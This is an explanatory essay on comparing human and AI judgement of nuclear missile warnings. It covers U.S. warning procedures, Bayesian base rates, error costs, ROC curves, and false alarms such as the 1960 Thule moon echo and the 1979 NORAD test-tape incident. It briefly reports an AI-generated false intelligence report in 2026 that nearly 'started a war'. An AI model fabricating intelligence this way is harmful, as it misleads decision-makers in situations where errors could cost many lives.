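# Is AI or human judgement more reliable for nuclear threat assessment, and how can the two be compared when attacks are so rare?

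## How a missile warning is judged, and where AI comes in

Nuclear threat assessment means judging whether a warning of nuclear attack reflects a real attack. The United States and Russia, among others, watch for missile launches with satellites and radars. When these detect something that looks like an attack, officers have minutes to work out what it is, because a leader may want to fire back before the enemy's warheads land. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so there is no record of how well people or machines judge a real one. Even so, militaries have automated parts of the work for decades, and the Pentagon now wants AI to do more of it.

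### From the satellite to the president

A detailed public account of the American procedure exists because the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, used freedom-of-information law to obtain a 2011 instruction from U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the parts of the 111-page document that censors did not black out. Hayes says STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, but thinks the main design still holds.

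*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) reports that infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust within seconds of launch and follow the missile while its engines burn. Once it comes over the horizon, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England track it separately. STRATCOM calls this pairing "dual phenomenology", or, more plainly, independent confirmation. The second report comes from a sensor that works on a different physical principle and does not share the first one's faults. Two satellites watching the same plume from different angles can locate the missile better than one, but they do not provide independent confirmation because both measure infrared and the same glare could mislead both. STRATCOM rates a sensor system "green" once it covers 75 per cent of the threat area, so a system with that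 rating may leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

The ground stations send the report to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, whose commander assesses possible attacks on North America and warns both governments. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the routine of the time. The officer in charge at NORAD queries the sensor sites directly. Meanwhile, the Pentagon opens a Missile Display Conference, a call that includes Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The NORAD officer tells everyone on the call whether the launch threatens North America. If the danger persists, a Threat Assessment Conference follows.

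Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write in *Prove It Before You Use It* that the president is brought in when sensor data give "medium or high confidence" of a threat. They report that American planning since 1979 has allowed 30 minutes from reliable warning to the launch of the land-based missiles. The launch sequence takes at least five of those minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the president's decision. They do not divide that time further. In the article's fictional opening scene, a sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, but this is not an official figure.

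The time available can also be much shorter than thirty minutes. Sankaran gives missile flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. The National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents at George Washington University, puts the warning time from the Defense Support Program, a series of American infrared satellites, at 25 to 30 minutes, except for missiles launched from submarines. If the launch sequence takes five minutes, an eight-minute flight leaves three minutes for everything else.

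Two White House memoranda indicate how long an assessment can take. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference at 4.42 pm and closed it at 4.49, after NORAD had found a computer error in one ground radar's system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told the national security adviser that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because this radar comes near the end of the warning sequence. Presumably a real attack would have shown up on other sensors first. The conference lasted seven minutes, which is more than a quarter of the 25-minute budget and nearly all of an eight-minute flight.

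The other memorandum, also from the National Security Archive, covers a conference on the evening of 14 March. Soviet forces had launched two missiles from the Kurile Islands, and one of them might have landed anywhere in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later, officers had established that both would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then, Strategic Air Command had already changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft had started to roll.

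### Four tasks and four outcomes

In the Kurile case, the warning system was working and the launches were real. The officers had to determine where the missiles were going and whether they were an attack. Debates about AI and nuclear warning often confuse such questions, so it helps to distinguish four tasks.

Handling a missile warning involves four tasks. The first is detecting a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. The second is identifying the type of object and its course. The third is threat assessment, which means judging whether the object is part of an attack. The fourth is deciding on a response, which is up to the national leader. Whether people or AI are more reliable is a question about the third task, and evidence about the others bears on it only indirectly. Agahi (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*,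 arguing that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat.

STRATCOM uses "discrimination" for the step that sorts threatening missile events from harmless ones by features such as location and direction. In the study of judgement, the word more broadly means the ability to tell real attacks from other events, regardless of how much evidence the judge requires before saying "attack".

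The third and fourth tasks can be separated in practice. Falcone and colleagues want the president to be able to order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning turns out to be false, which would let a leader take an alarm seriously without acting irrevocably. A bad assessment therefore doesn't have to lead to war, though under the present time limits it comes uncomfortably close to doing so.

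Any judge of a warning, human or machine, can end up in one of four places.

| | The judge says "attack" | The judge says "no attack" |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack is under way** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **No attack is under way** | False alarm | Correct dismissal |

STRATCOM's official error categories do not match these. In its rules for regional missile warning, a "false report" is a released report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release, and a "mission failure" is a qualifying event for which an operator did not release a report. Both categories cover errors about events, so an accurate report of the Kurile launches would not have counted as a false report, even if someone had then mistaken the launches for the start of a war.

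The number of misses and false alarms a judge makes depends partly on the threshold, the level of evidence at which the judge reports an attack. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. STRATCOM sets different thresholds for different users. Commanders of forces in a region face missiles with short flight times, so their warning system is designed for speed, even if that means more false reports. Warning of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". Operators of the regional system normally have to take two separate actions to release a report, but a site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. STRATCOM says the balance can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Hayes finds this hard to reconcile with the repeated demand for unambiguous information, since real-world information is usually degraded. The two systems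 also share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in that equipment could affect both.

### Three kinds of machine

"AI" covers at least three sorts of program here, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of AI follows fixed if-then rules written by experts. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this "first wave" AI and note that nuclear operations have relied on it for decades. It always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can trace why. It does well in predictable settings but often does badly in situations the experts did not foresee.

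A trained classifier learns its rules from examples. Developers give it labelled sensor records, and it adjusts itself until it can sort new records into the same categories. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing one for the U.S. Space Force in 2024. Agahi says the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. Most such systems today are neural networks, which are opaque. Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that operators may be unable to find out how the program reached its answer or to reproduce that answer. Horowitz and colleagues add that an adversary can craft data that make a neural network misidentify its input with high confidence.

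Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and give reasons in words. They are also neural networks, so they are opaque too, but they can take in a wider range of material. A classifier that works on infrared signatures cannot assess whether a surprise attack this week would make political sense, whereas a language model can write a fluent paragraph on the question and summarise the radar data and the morning's intelligence. That brings it much closer to the third task, but fluent text can be false. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI used for intelligence and early warning may invent material and so distort the assessment of a nuclear threat. It refers to a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran in the spring of 2026.

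### What is in use in 2026, and what the Pentagon wants

Agahi describes the American systems now in service as semi-automated. Software helps to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series the U.S. military began launching in 1970. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the service is about to start fielding a new missile-warning architecture.

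The Space Force adopted a three-tier AI framework in March 2026, and the most specialised tier includes tools that help missile-warning operators identify the threats they are tracking (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*). Contractors have been promising more than that for years. In 2020, a Raytheon engineer described work on both "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" AI for FORGE, a ground system for missile-warning data (Fox News, *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*). This was a vendor describing work in progress, so it is weak evidence of what operators use in 2026.

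The most explicit request came in September 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. It asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", software that would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. According to the requirements quoted in Military Times, results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should issue "actionable, confidence-scored alerts", which could go to an analyst who must approve each step, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process. Companies should show that their product is faster and more accurate than existing systems at detecting events, characterising them and identifying who was responsible.

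Most of this belongs to detection and identification, and the request covers missile threats in general without specifically mentioning nuclear attack. The quoted wording would allow a confidence score for the label "missile", which belongs to the second task, or for "attack", which belongs to the third. A score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about nine in ten alerts marked 90 per cent should turn out to be real. The Defense Innovation Unit can check calibration for missile launches, which are frequent, but not for nuclear attacks. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars.

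Nuclear warning is probably not the main focus of the Pentagon's AI effort. Scharre and Depp (2026) think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continue. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a more alarmed account in The New Republic, points to AI in systems meant to predict a launch. Predicting a launch is a separate problem from judging a warning that has already arrived, though a forecast could easily influence that judgement.

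Much remains secret. STRATCOM withheld its ten measures of how well regional warning performs, and no current public figures show how many events the system detects and dismisses each day. Hayes assumes that various AI applications now supplement the system, and he can only hope that other nuclear-armed states will publish their own procedures.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, which is somewhat stronger than the text. On either reading, the promise concerns the fourth task. A government could leave the whole assessment to software, have it report to the president that an attack was near certain, and still keep the promise as long as the president gave the order.

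Later statements have mostly covered the same issues. India argued at the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). After Xi met President Donald Trump in September 2026, the Chinese summary included the broader statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which does not specifically mention warning systems. The American summary, which War on the Rocks also quotes, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. A December 2026 declaration by parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons explicitly mentions early warning, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

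### The case for AI and the case against

People who want more AI in early warning start from the volume of data. Agahi argues that analysts may not get through it fast enough in a crisis, and that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles or notice odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors would be useful because technical faults have caused several past false alarms. Messmer thinks that if machines recognise patterns faster than people, leaders will have longer to think and de-escalate. Sankaran sees less value in speed, since the existing system is already very quick. He would prefer an algorithm that learns from past false alerts and looks for reasons to think that no attack is happening. It would be difficult to train, because there have been few serious false alerts and there are no examples of a real nuclear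 attack, which it would also need to recognise.

Opponents have the third task in mind. They argue that people have caught false alarms by using knowledge the sensors did not supply. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite alert partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Horowitz and colleagues see benefits in automation but call it brittle and less able than people to react to events in their broader context. Falcone and colleagues worry that operators will lose the means to check warnings. Their fictional sergeant used to compare every warning with his sensor's settings and raw output, but new software no longer lets him see the raw data. He still has a role in judging the warning but has only the machine's answer to go on. This makes him prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available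 evidence against it. This is a strong argument against software that hides the raw data, but a weaker one against AI in general, because a designer could leave the data on the screen. The historical argument is also limited, because the fact that people caught a false alarm does not show that a program with the same information would have missed it.

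## How base rates and costs decide whether to believe an alarm

Whether an officer or a program assesses a warning, how far to believe it depends on the quality of the sensor and on the base rate, which is how probable an attack was before the alarm. Because attacks are so rare, a sensor that is right on 99.9 per cent of days can still be wrong nearly every time it reports one. The decision to say "attack" or "no attack" also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

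### What a single alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20 per cent equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Let A stand for an attack, N for no attack and E for the evidence, in this case an alarm. With an upright bar for "given", Bayes' rule is

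P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ P(E)

The same formula holds with N in place of A. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), the overall chance of an alarm, and leaves

P(A | E) ÷ P(N | E) = [P(A) ÷ P(N)] × [P(E | A) ÷ P(E | N)]

The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none.

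The rest of this discussion uses one example, and all its figures are illustrative assumptions. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent a year, spread evenly, or about 2.7 in a million on any one day. The sensor catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, so its likelihood ratio is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999. Multiplying the odds before the alarm, 0.0000027, by 999 gives 0.0027, so after one alarm the chance of an attack is about 0.27 per cent.

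Counting days gives the same answer. In a million days, or roughly 2,700 years, there would be two or three attacks. The sensor would almost certainly detect them all, but it would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in about 366 would be real. The alarm is still valuable evidence, since it makes an attack nearly a thousand times more probable than it was that morning, but that earlier probability was very low.

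People find it hard to accept that an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test finds every case but wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. A person picked at random who tests positive has only a 9 per cent chance of being ill, because 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about ten false ones. The article also describes how police in Cardiff scanned some 170,000 faces at a football final in 2017. Their software flagged 2,470 people as possible suspects, 2,297 of them wrongly. Those errors were only a little over 1 per cent of the crowd but 93 per cent of the alerts.

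*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes a 1958 test of the DEW Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic that watched for Soviet bombers. American aircraft flew through it 73 times, and the main search radars detected every flight. But the automatic alarm on those radars went off about 9,750 times during the four-month test. Staff judged that real aircraft had set off only 14 per cent of these alarms, and none of those aircraft was attacking. Clouds, ice and electronic interference probably caused most of the other alarms. A second type of radar sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators stopped trusting it.

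### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor of the same quality also raises the alarm. If its false alarms are unrelated to the first sensor's, its likelihood ratio is also 999. The odds of an attack then rise from 0.0027 to about 2.7, which is a probability of about 73 per cent.

That jump depends entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Once one sensor has fired, the second sensor's likelihood ratio is how often it fires when the attack is real, divided by how often it fires when the first alarm was false. Suppose some shared cause, such as glare, a software fault or a stray satellite, sets off the second sensor in 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms. Its likelihood ratio then drops from 999 to about 10, and the probability of a real attack after both alarms is only about 2.7 per cent. Engineers would gain almost nothing by improving the second sensor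 in other ways, because its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10 while it shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms.

Silence from the second sensor is more robust evidence. A sensor that misses one attack in 1,000 is 999 times more likely to stay silent when there is no attack than when there is one, so its silence returns the odds to what they were before either sensor reported anything. With the shared fault, silence is still about 900 times more likely when there is no attack. Commanders relied on this kind of evidence in June 1980, when a faulty NORAD computer reported missiles launched from submarines. They called off further action because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The reasoning fails if something could make both sensors miss the same attack, such as an enemy blinding them.

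### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported what looked like a missile attack on North America. Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States built to give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. The best source is Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Defense Command history. The radar had four fixed antennas, which sent out two flat beams at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer could estimate an object's path and where it would land from its position, course and speed.

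That day the rising moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest level. But no predictions of impact followed, so the staff treated the alarm as false.

The radar had received strong echoes. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that its pulses travelled 240,000 miles to the moon and came back after 2.6 seconds. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about three hundredths of a second. But a radar that sends repeated pulses calculates distance from the time since the latest pulse, so a late echo of an earlier pulse can look like an echo from something close.

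Later accounts are more dramatic than Ray's, and they disagree about what the radar showed. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from the early 1960s, describes signs of a single missile. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives the number as "dozens", a Time piece about a television re-creation reports more than a hundred unknown objects, and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports nearly 1,000 missiles. Ray gives no number. Today I Found Out also says the system started up on the day of the alarm, but a declassified NORAD history dates the site's initial capability to 30 September 1960, five days earlier, and the start of fully automatic operation to 31 January 1961.

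Accounts of the mood at headquarters also differ. Time wrote of a "frantic flap" across the continent, whereas the National Security Archive says that people quickly understood the report to be false. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some sources describe calm checking and others something close to panic. Ray describes calm. Official historians have some reason to play down a fright, but Ray's account is also the closest to the records.

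The 99.9 per cent figure appears in the later literature. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Ahuja's *Man and Machine* (2013), writes that level five meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood that someone had launched a missile attack, and Wright gives the same certainty. Ray does not mention it. The closest figure in his history is a 99 per cent detection capability planned for sites with both search and tracking radars. Thule had no tracking radar yet. The designers had wanted some there, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had prevented it, and construction of the first began only that month.

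If someone at NORAD did attach 99.9 per cent to level five, the number could have meant that the radar would detect 999 attacks in 1,000, or that harmless events would cause such an alarm only once in 1,000 opportunities. Both are properties of the sensor. The probability that an attack was under way also depends on the base rate, which here is how likely a Soviet attack was that day before the alarm, and a radar can't measure that. With the base rate assumed above, an alarm would need a likelihood ratio of about 365 million to justify 99.9 per cent confidence in an attack. Nobody could have demonstrated a ratio close to that for a radar in its first week of service.

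Even a modest claim about the rate of false alarms would have been unreliable, because a calculated rate covers only the causes the designers thought of. The 1957 specification for BMEWS required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but as Wright points out, nobody had considered the moon. Suppose the designers were 99 per cent sure that the sensor in the example worked as intended, and allowed a 1 per cent chance of an undiscovered fault that would set it off every day. That small doubt raises the overall chance of a false alarm on a given day from the calculated 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and lowers the likelihood ratio from 999 to about 91.

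MacKenzie's account adds a reason for dismissing the alarm that Ray does not mention. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Slemon, thought the Soviet Union most unlikely to attack while he was there. Slemon also knew that the system had been running for only four days. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, carried the Khrushchev story about a year after the event, so it is not a late invention. MacKenzie, like Ray, also reports that the impact predictions were missing. The war-room map should have shown ellipses shrinking around the targets, and there were none. Probably there were several reasons to dismiss the alarm, and people later remembered the one that made the best story.

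In Bayes' terms, the missing predictions and Khrushchev's visit were different kinds of evidence. The missing predictions counted as a second sensor that had detected nothing. If a real attack would produce predictions 99 per cent of the time and a false alarm would produce them half the time (again, invented figures), their absence divides the odds of an attack by 50. Khrushchev's visit instead lowered the base rate. Amerikai Magyar Szó argued that an attack would have been more credible if he had been working from a blast shelter. Slemon's inference was sound, but the BMEWS computer could not have made it because it had no input for the whereabouts of Soviet leaders. A modern program could have one if its designers thought to include it.

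Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment on the site set off one fan at a time, which did not worry the staff much. Then satellites and their debris began to set off both fans at Thule and at the second BMEWS site, in Clear, Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 solved the problem. The fans at both sites belonged to the same type of radar and had the same weakness, so anyone who counted them as four separate confirmations would have been badly misled.

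### Where the base rate comes from

The assumed 0.1 per cent a year is a round number. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) looked for serious attempts at a better estimate and found a handful of studies from seven decades. One of them, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), models only particular routes to nuclear war. The 2018 model has 14 scenarios, which range from a deliberate first strike to a strike by a state that wrongly believes it is retaliating. It comes with a dataset of 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war.

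Baum and colleagues nevertheless refuse to give a probability, because estimating one from the incidents would require knowing how close each came to war, and experts disagree about that. One study they cite finds that many incidents came quite close, while another finds that none has since the Second World War. Accounts of the same incident can also conflict. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine commander may have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and only another officer's refusal may have prevented its use. Other accounts say the submarine was never close to firing it.

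A forecaster who still wants a number can use Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1 in n + 2. Sixty incidents without nuclear war give a chance of 1 in 62, or 1.6 per cent, per incident. At a little under one incident a year, that is about 1.3 per cent a year. The number of incidents barely affects this annual figure, since a list of 16 or 600 over the same period would also give between 1 and 1.5 per cent. The figure mostly reflects the length of the record, a little over 70 years, and Laplace's starting assumption that every probability is equally plausible. A forecaster could reasonably divide it by ten because engineers have since removed many causes of false alarms.

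Other estimates are guesses. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) reports yearly figures of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, and some people guess higher. History can't settle which is right. If the true yearly probability of an attack were 1 per cent, the probability of no attack in the 66 years since the Thule alarm would be about 52 per cent. At 0.01 per cent a year, it would be 99 per cent. The absence of attacks therefore favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about two, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 100.

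These figures also cover nuclear war anywhere, whereas the officer at the console needs the chance of a missile attack on one country. They include wars that the officer's own side might start by misreading a false alarm, which can't count as evidence that the alarm is true. Correcting for both lowers the base rate, but nobody knows by how much.

Much of the remaining spread comes from the choice of reference class, the group of cases one compares the present case with. Baum and colleagues give an example from baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, a rate of 1.8 per cent, but in 2018 bookmakers gave them a 17 per cent chance because that year's team was good. Scientific American gives a medical example: a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever no longer belongs in the same reference class as the general public, so a positive test is much more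 likely to be correct for that patient.

A nuclear crisis makes an attack more likely before any alarm sounds, just as a rash and a fever make a disease more likely before any test. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 on a particular day, the odds are 1 to 999, and one alarm from the same sensor brings them to exactly even, or 50 per cent. That daily chance is compatible with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent if the whole risk falls on one such day and none on the other 364. The daily average of 2.7 in a million may therefore be too high for an ordinary day and far too low for a day of crisis. The National Security Archive similarly describes a "bolt from the blue" as a remote prospect during the Cold War, and war as more likely to grow out of a confrontation.

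The table sets out the chance of an attack for each combination.

| Assumed base rate | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms, with the 10% shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.03% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 1% a year | 2.7% | 96% | 21% |
| Crisis: 0.1% a day | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |

A reasonable person could defend any of the three yearly figures, but with two independent alarms they lead to conclusions ranging from "probably false" to "almost certainly real". Improving the judge, whether human or machine, does not remove this disagreement, although better sensors make it matter less. Software can also hide the disagreement, because a program trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events has a 50% starting probability of attack built in, unless its developers correct the output.

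Crises may also affect the sensors, which complicates the table. More aircraft fly, forces move and test launches become harder to read. If the rate of false alarms rose tenfold in a crisis, to one day in 100, a single alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 50 per cent. People may well react to the tension alone. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if relations with Moscow had been more strained or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Some of that reaction would be justified, since the base rate really would have been higher, but it is hard to know how much.

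### What each mistake costs

A probability doesn't yet say what to do with the alarm. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. If the probability of an attack is p, saying "attack" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only when there is no attack. Saying "no attack" has an expected cost of p × M. It makes sense to say "attack" only when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M. Rearranged, this becomes

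p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

so the odds of an attack must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a false alarm is ten times as costly, the odds must be better than ten to one, which means a probability of about 91 per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50 per cent will do, and a ratio of 100 requires about 99 per cent.

With a ratio of ten, a single alarm in the example is never enough, even in the crisis. Two independent alarms are easily enough in the crisis but not on an ordinary day, when they reach only 73 per cent. The two alarms with a shared fault reach odds of 9.99 to one, just short of the required ten to one, so the decision can depend heavily on a guess about how often sensors fail together.

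A false alarm can be the worse mistake, even though a miss means that nuclear weapons land without warning, because M counts only the extra harm caused by missing the attack. A warning does not stop the missiles, so most people in the target area would die whatever the officer said. M includes the deaths of those who could have taken shelter in time. The rest of M depends on what the country loses by failing to act before the warheads arrive, which for military planners has mainly been the ability to strike back.

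Forces that can survive an attack therefore raise the probability of attack required before acting on an alarm. In the early 1960s American retaliation relied on bombers that had to be in the air before the missiles landed. Wainstein and colleagues report that Strategic Air Command kept half its B-52s ready to take off within the 15 minutes that BMEWS could provide, so a missed attack might have destroyed most of them on the ground. Planners expected warning to matter less once missiles in submarines and hardened silos could "ride out" an attack. To use invented numbers, if a false alarm that starts a war does 100 units of harm and losing the means to retaliate also does 100, the required probability is 50 per cent. If surviving submarines reduce the harm from a missed attack to 1, the required probability rises to 99 per cent, even with the same sensors and the same judge.

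Wright therefore thinks the United States should take its land-based missiles off high alert, since its submarines already ensure that it can retaliate. The main argument against him is that the decision depends on more than F and M. Baum and colleagues mention the common belief that high alert deters attack but also raises the chance of an accidental launch. If high alert does deter attack, a country that visibly waits for certainty could tempt an enemy to strike first, which would raise the base rate. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be large to offset a ratio of 100.

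The harm done by a false alarm depends on the action that follows it. Bombers can take off on an uncertain warning and turn back, which Wainstein and colleagues point out was not possible with missiles. The *4-Minute Nightmare* report says that leaders would have had at least two hours to check an alarm before sending bombers the final order to attack. If scrambling bombers in error does a hundredth of the harm of losing them on the ground, a 1 per cent probability of attack is enough to justify it. A sensible system therefore needs several thresholds, with a low one for waking people up and a very high one for anything irreversible. Even reversible precautions carry some risk, because the other side can see bombers taking off. In 1980 an American defence official could not assure reporters that Soviet officers would never respond to a false American alert with an alert of their own.

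### Why error counts can mislead

The cost rule sets how strong the evidence should be before a judge calls an event an attack. Engineers and psychologists separate this threshold from the judge's ability to tell attacks from other events by using a graph called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar.

Drawing one starts with a judge giving every event a score for how much it looks like an attack. The judge says "attack" if the score is above a threshold and "no attack" if it is below. Each possible threshold gives one point on the graph, with the share of real attacks that the judge catches on the vertical axis and the share of harmless events that cause a false alarm on the horizontal axis. The points form a curve from the bottom left corner, where the judge never says "attack", to the top right, where the judge always does. Random guessing gives the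 diagonal between them. A better judge has a curve that bulges further towards the top left, where the judge would catch every attack without a false alarm.

The whole ROC curve shows discrimination, which is how well a system separates attacks from harmless events. The area under the curve, a common summary, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. The threshold selects one point on the curve.

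So two judges can have exactly the same discrimination and very different records. Suppose that the scores for attacks and for ordinary days both follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart that a threshold halfway between them gives the error rates of the sensor in the example. Moving the threshold one standard deviation either way has these results, with the base rate at 0.1 per cent a year:

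| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Chance of an attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 day in 55 | 1 attack in 46,000 | 0.015% |
| Halfway | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 attack in 1,000 | 0.27% |
| High | 1 day in 46,000 | 1 attack in 55 | 11% |

The judge with the low threshold would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks and the one with the high threshold about once in 127 years, even though the two are equally good at telling an attack from an ordinary day. Counting only false alarms would make the second look hundreds of times more reliable. If one were an officer and the other a program, the difference in their false alarm rates would come from their thresholds and couldn't show whether people or machines judge better.

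The extreme case, in the bottom left corner of the graph, is a judge who never reports an attack. Since 1960, an officer or a one-line program could have answered "no attack" to every nuclear warning without examining it and had a perfect record, with no false alarms and, because nobody has attacked, no misses.

The graph also shows which threshold is best. Expected cost is p × M × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × F × A, where H is the share of attacks caught and A is the share of harmless events that cause a false alarm. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both H and A. This is worthwhile as long as the gain in H, divided by the increase in A, is greater than

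(F ÷ M) × (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is now the base rate. The ratio of gain to increase is the slope of the ROC curve, and it equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold. The best threshold is therefore the point where the slope has fallen to this value. It is the same rule as before, applied to the setting of the threshold in advance instead of to a single alarm.

On the example's ordinary day, with a cost ratio of ten, the required slope is about 3.65 million. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best threshold would then miss roughly one attack in four and give a false alarm about once in 60 million days. On the crisis day, it would miss about one attack in 18. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on the extreme tails of the bell curves, which nobody could check against real events. But whatever the shape of the curves, a judge who follows the rule has to demand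 far stronger evidence on a quiet day than in a crisis. Anyone who keeps one threshold for both, whether from habit or because a programmer fixed it, will have the wrong one on at least one of those days.

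## What the record of false alarms shows about people and machines

Researchers have no real attack to study, so they have to learn how people and machines judge a warning mainly from false alarms. In three of the four main cases here, a warning system reported what looked like an attack, and people decided that it wasn't one. In the fourth, which did not involve nuclear weapons, the crew of an American warship misread largely correct data and shot down an airliner.

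### Test data on the live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens in Colorado showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles, 1,400 according to the National Security Archive. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live warning system. In an explanation for President Jimmy Carter, Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the display was false, and that they were right to start alerting others (relayed in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

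Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute they noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. The infrared satellites and the radars were working but had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference resolved the alarm in under six minutes. A short Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

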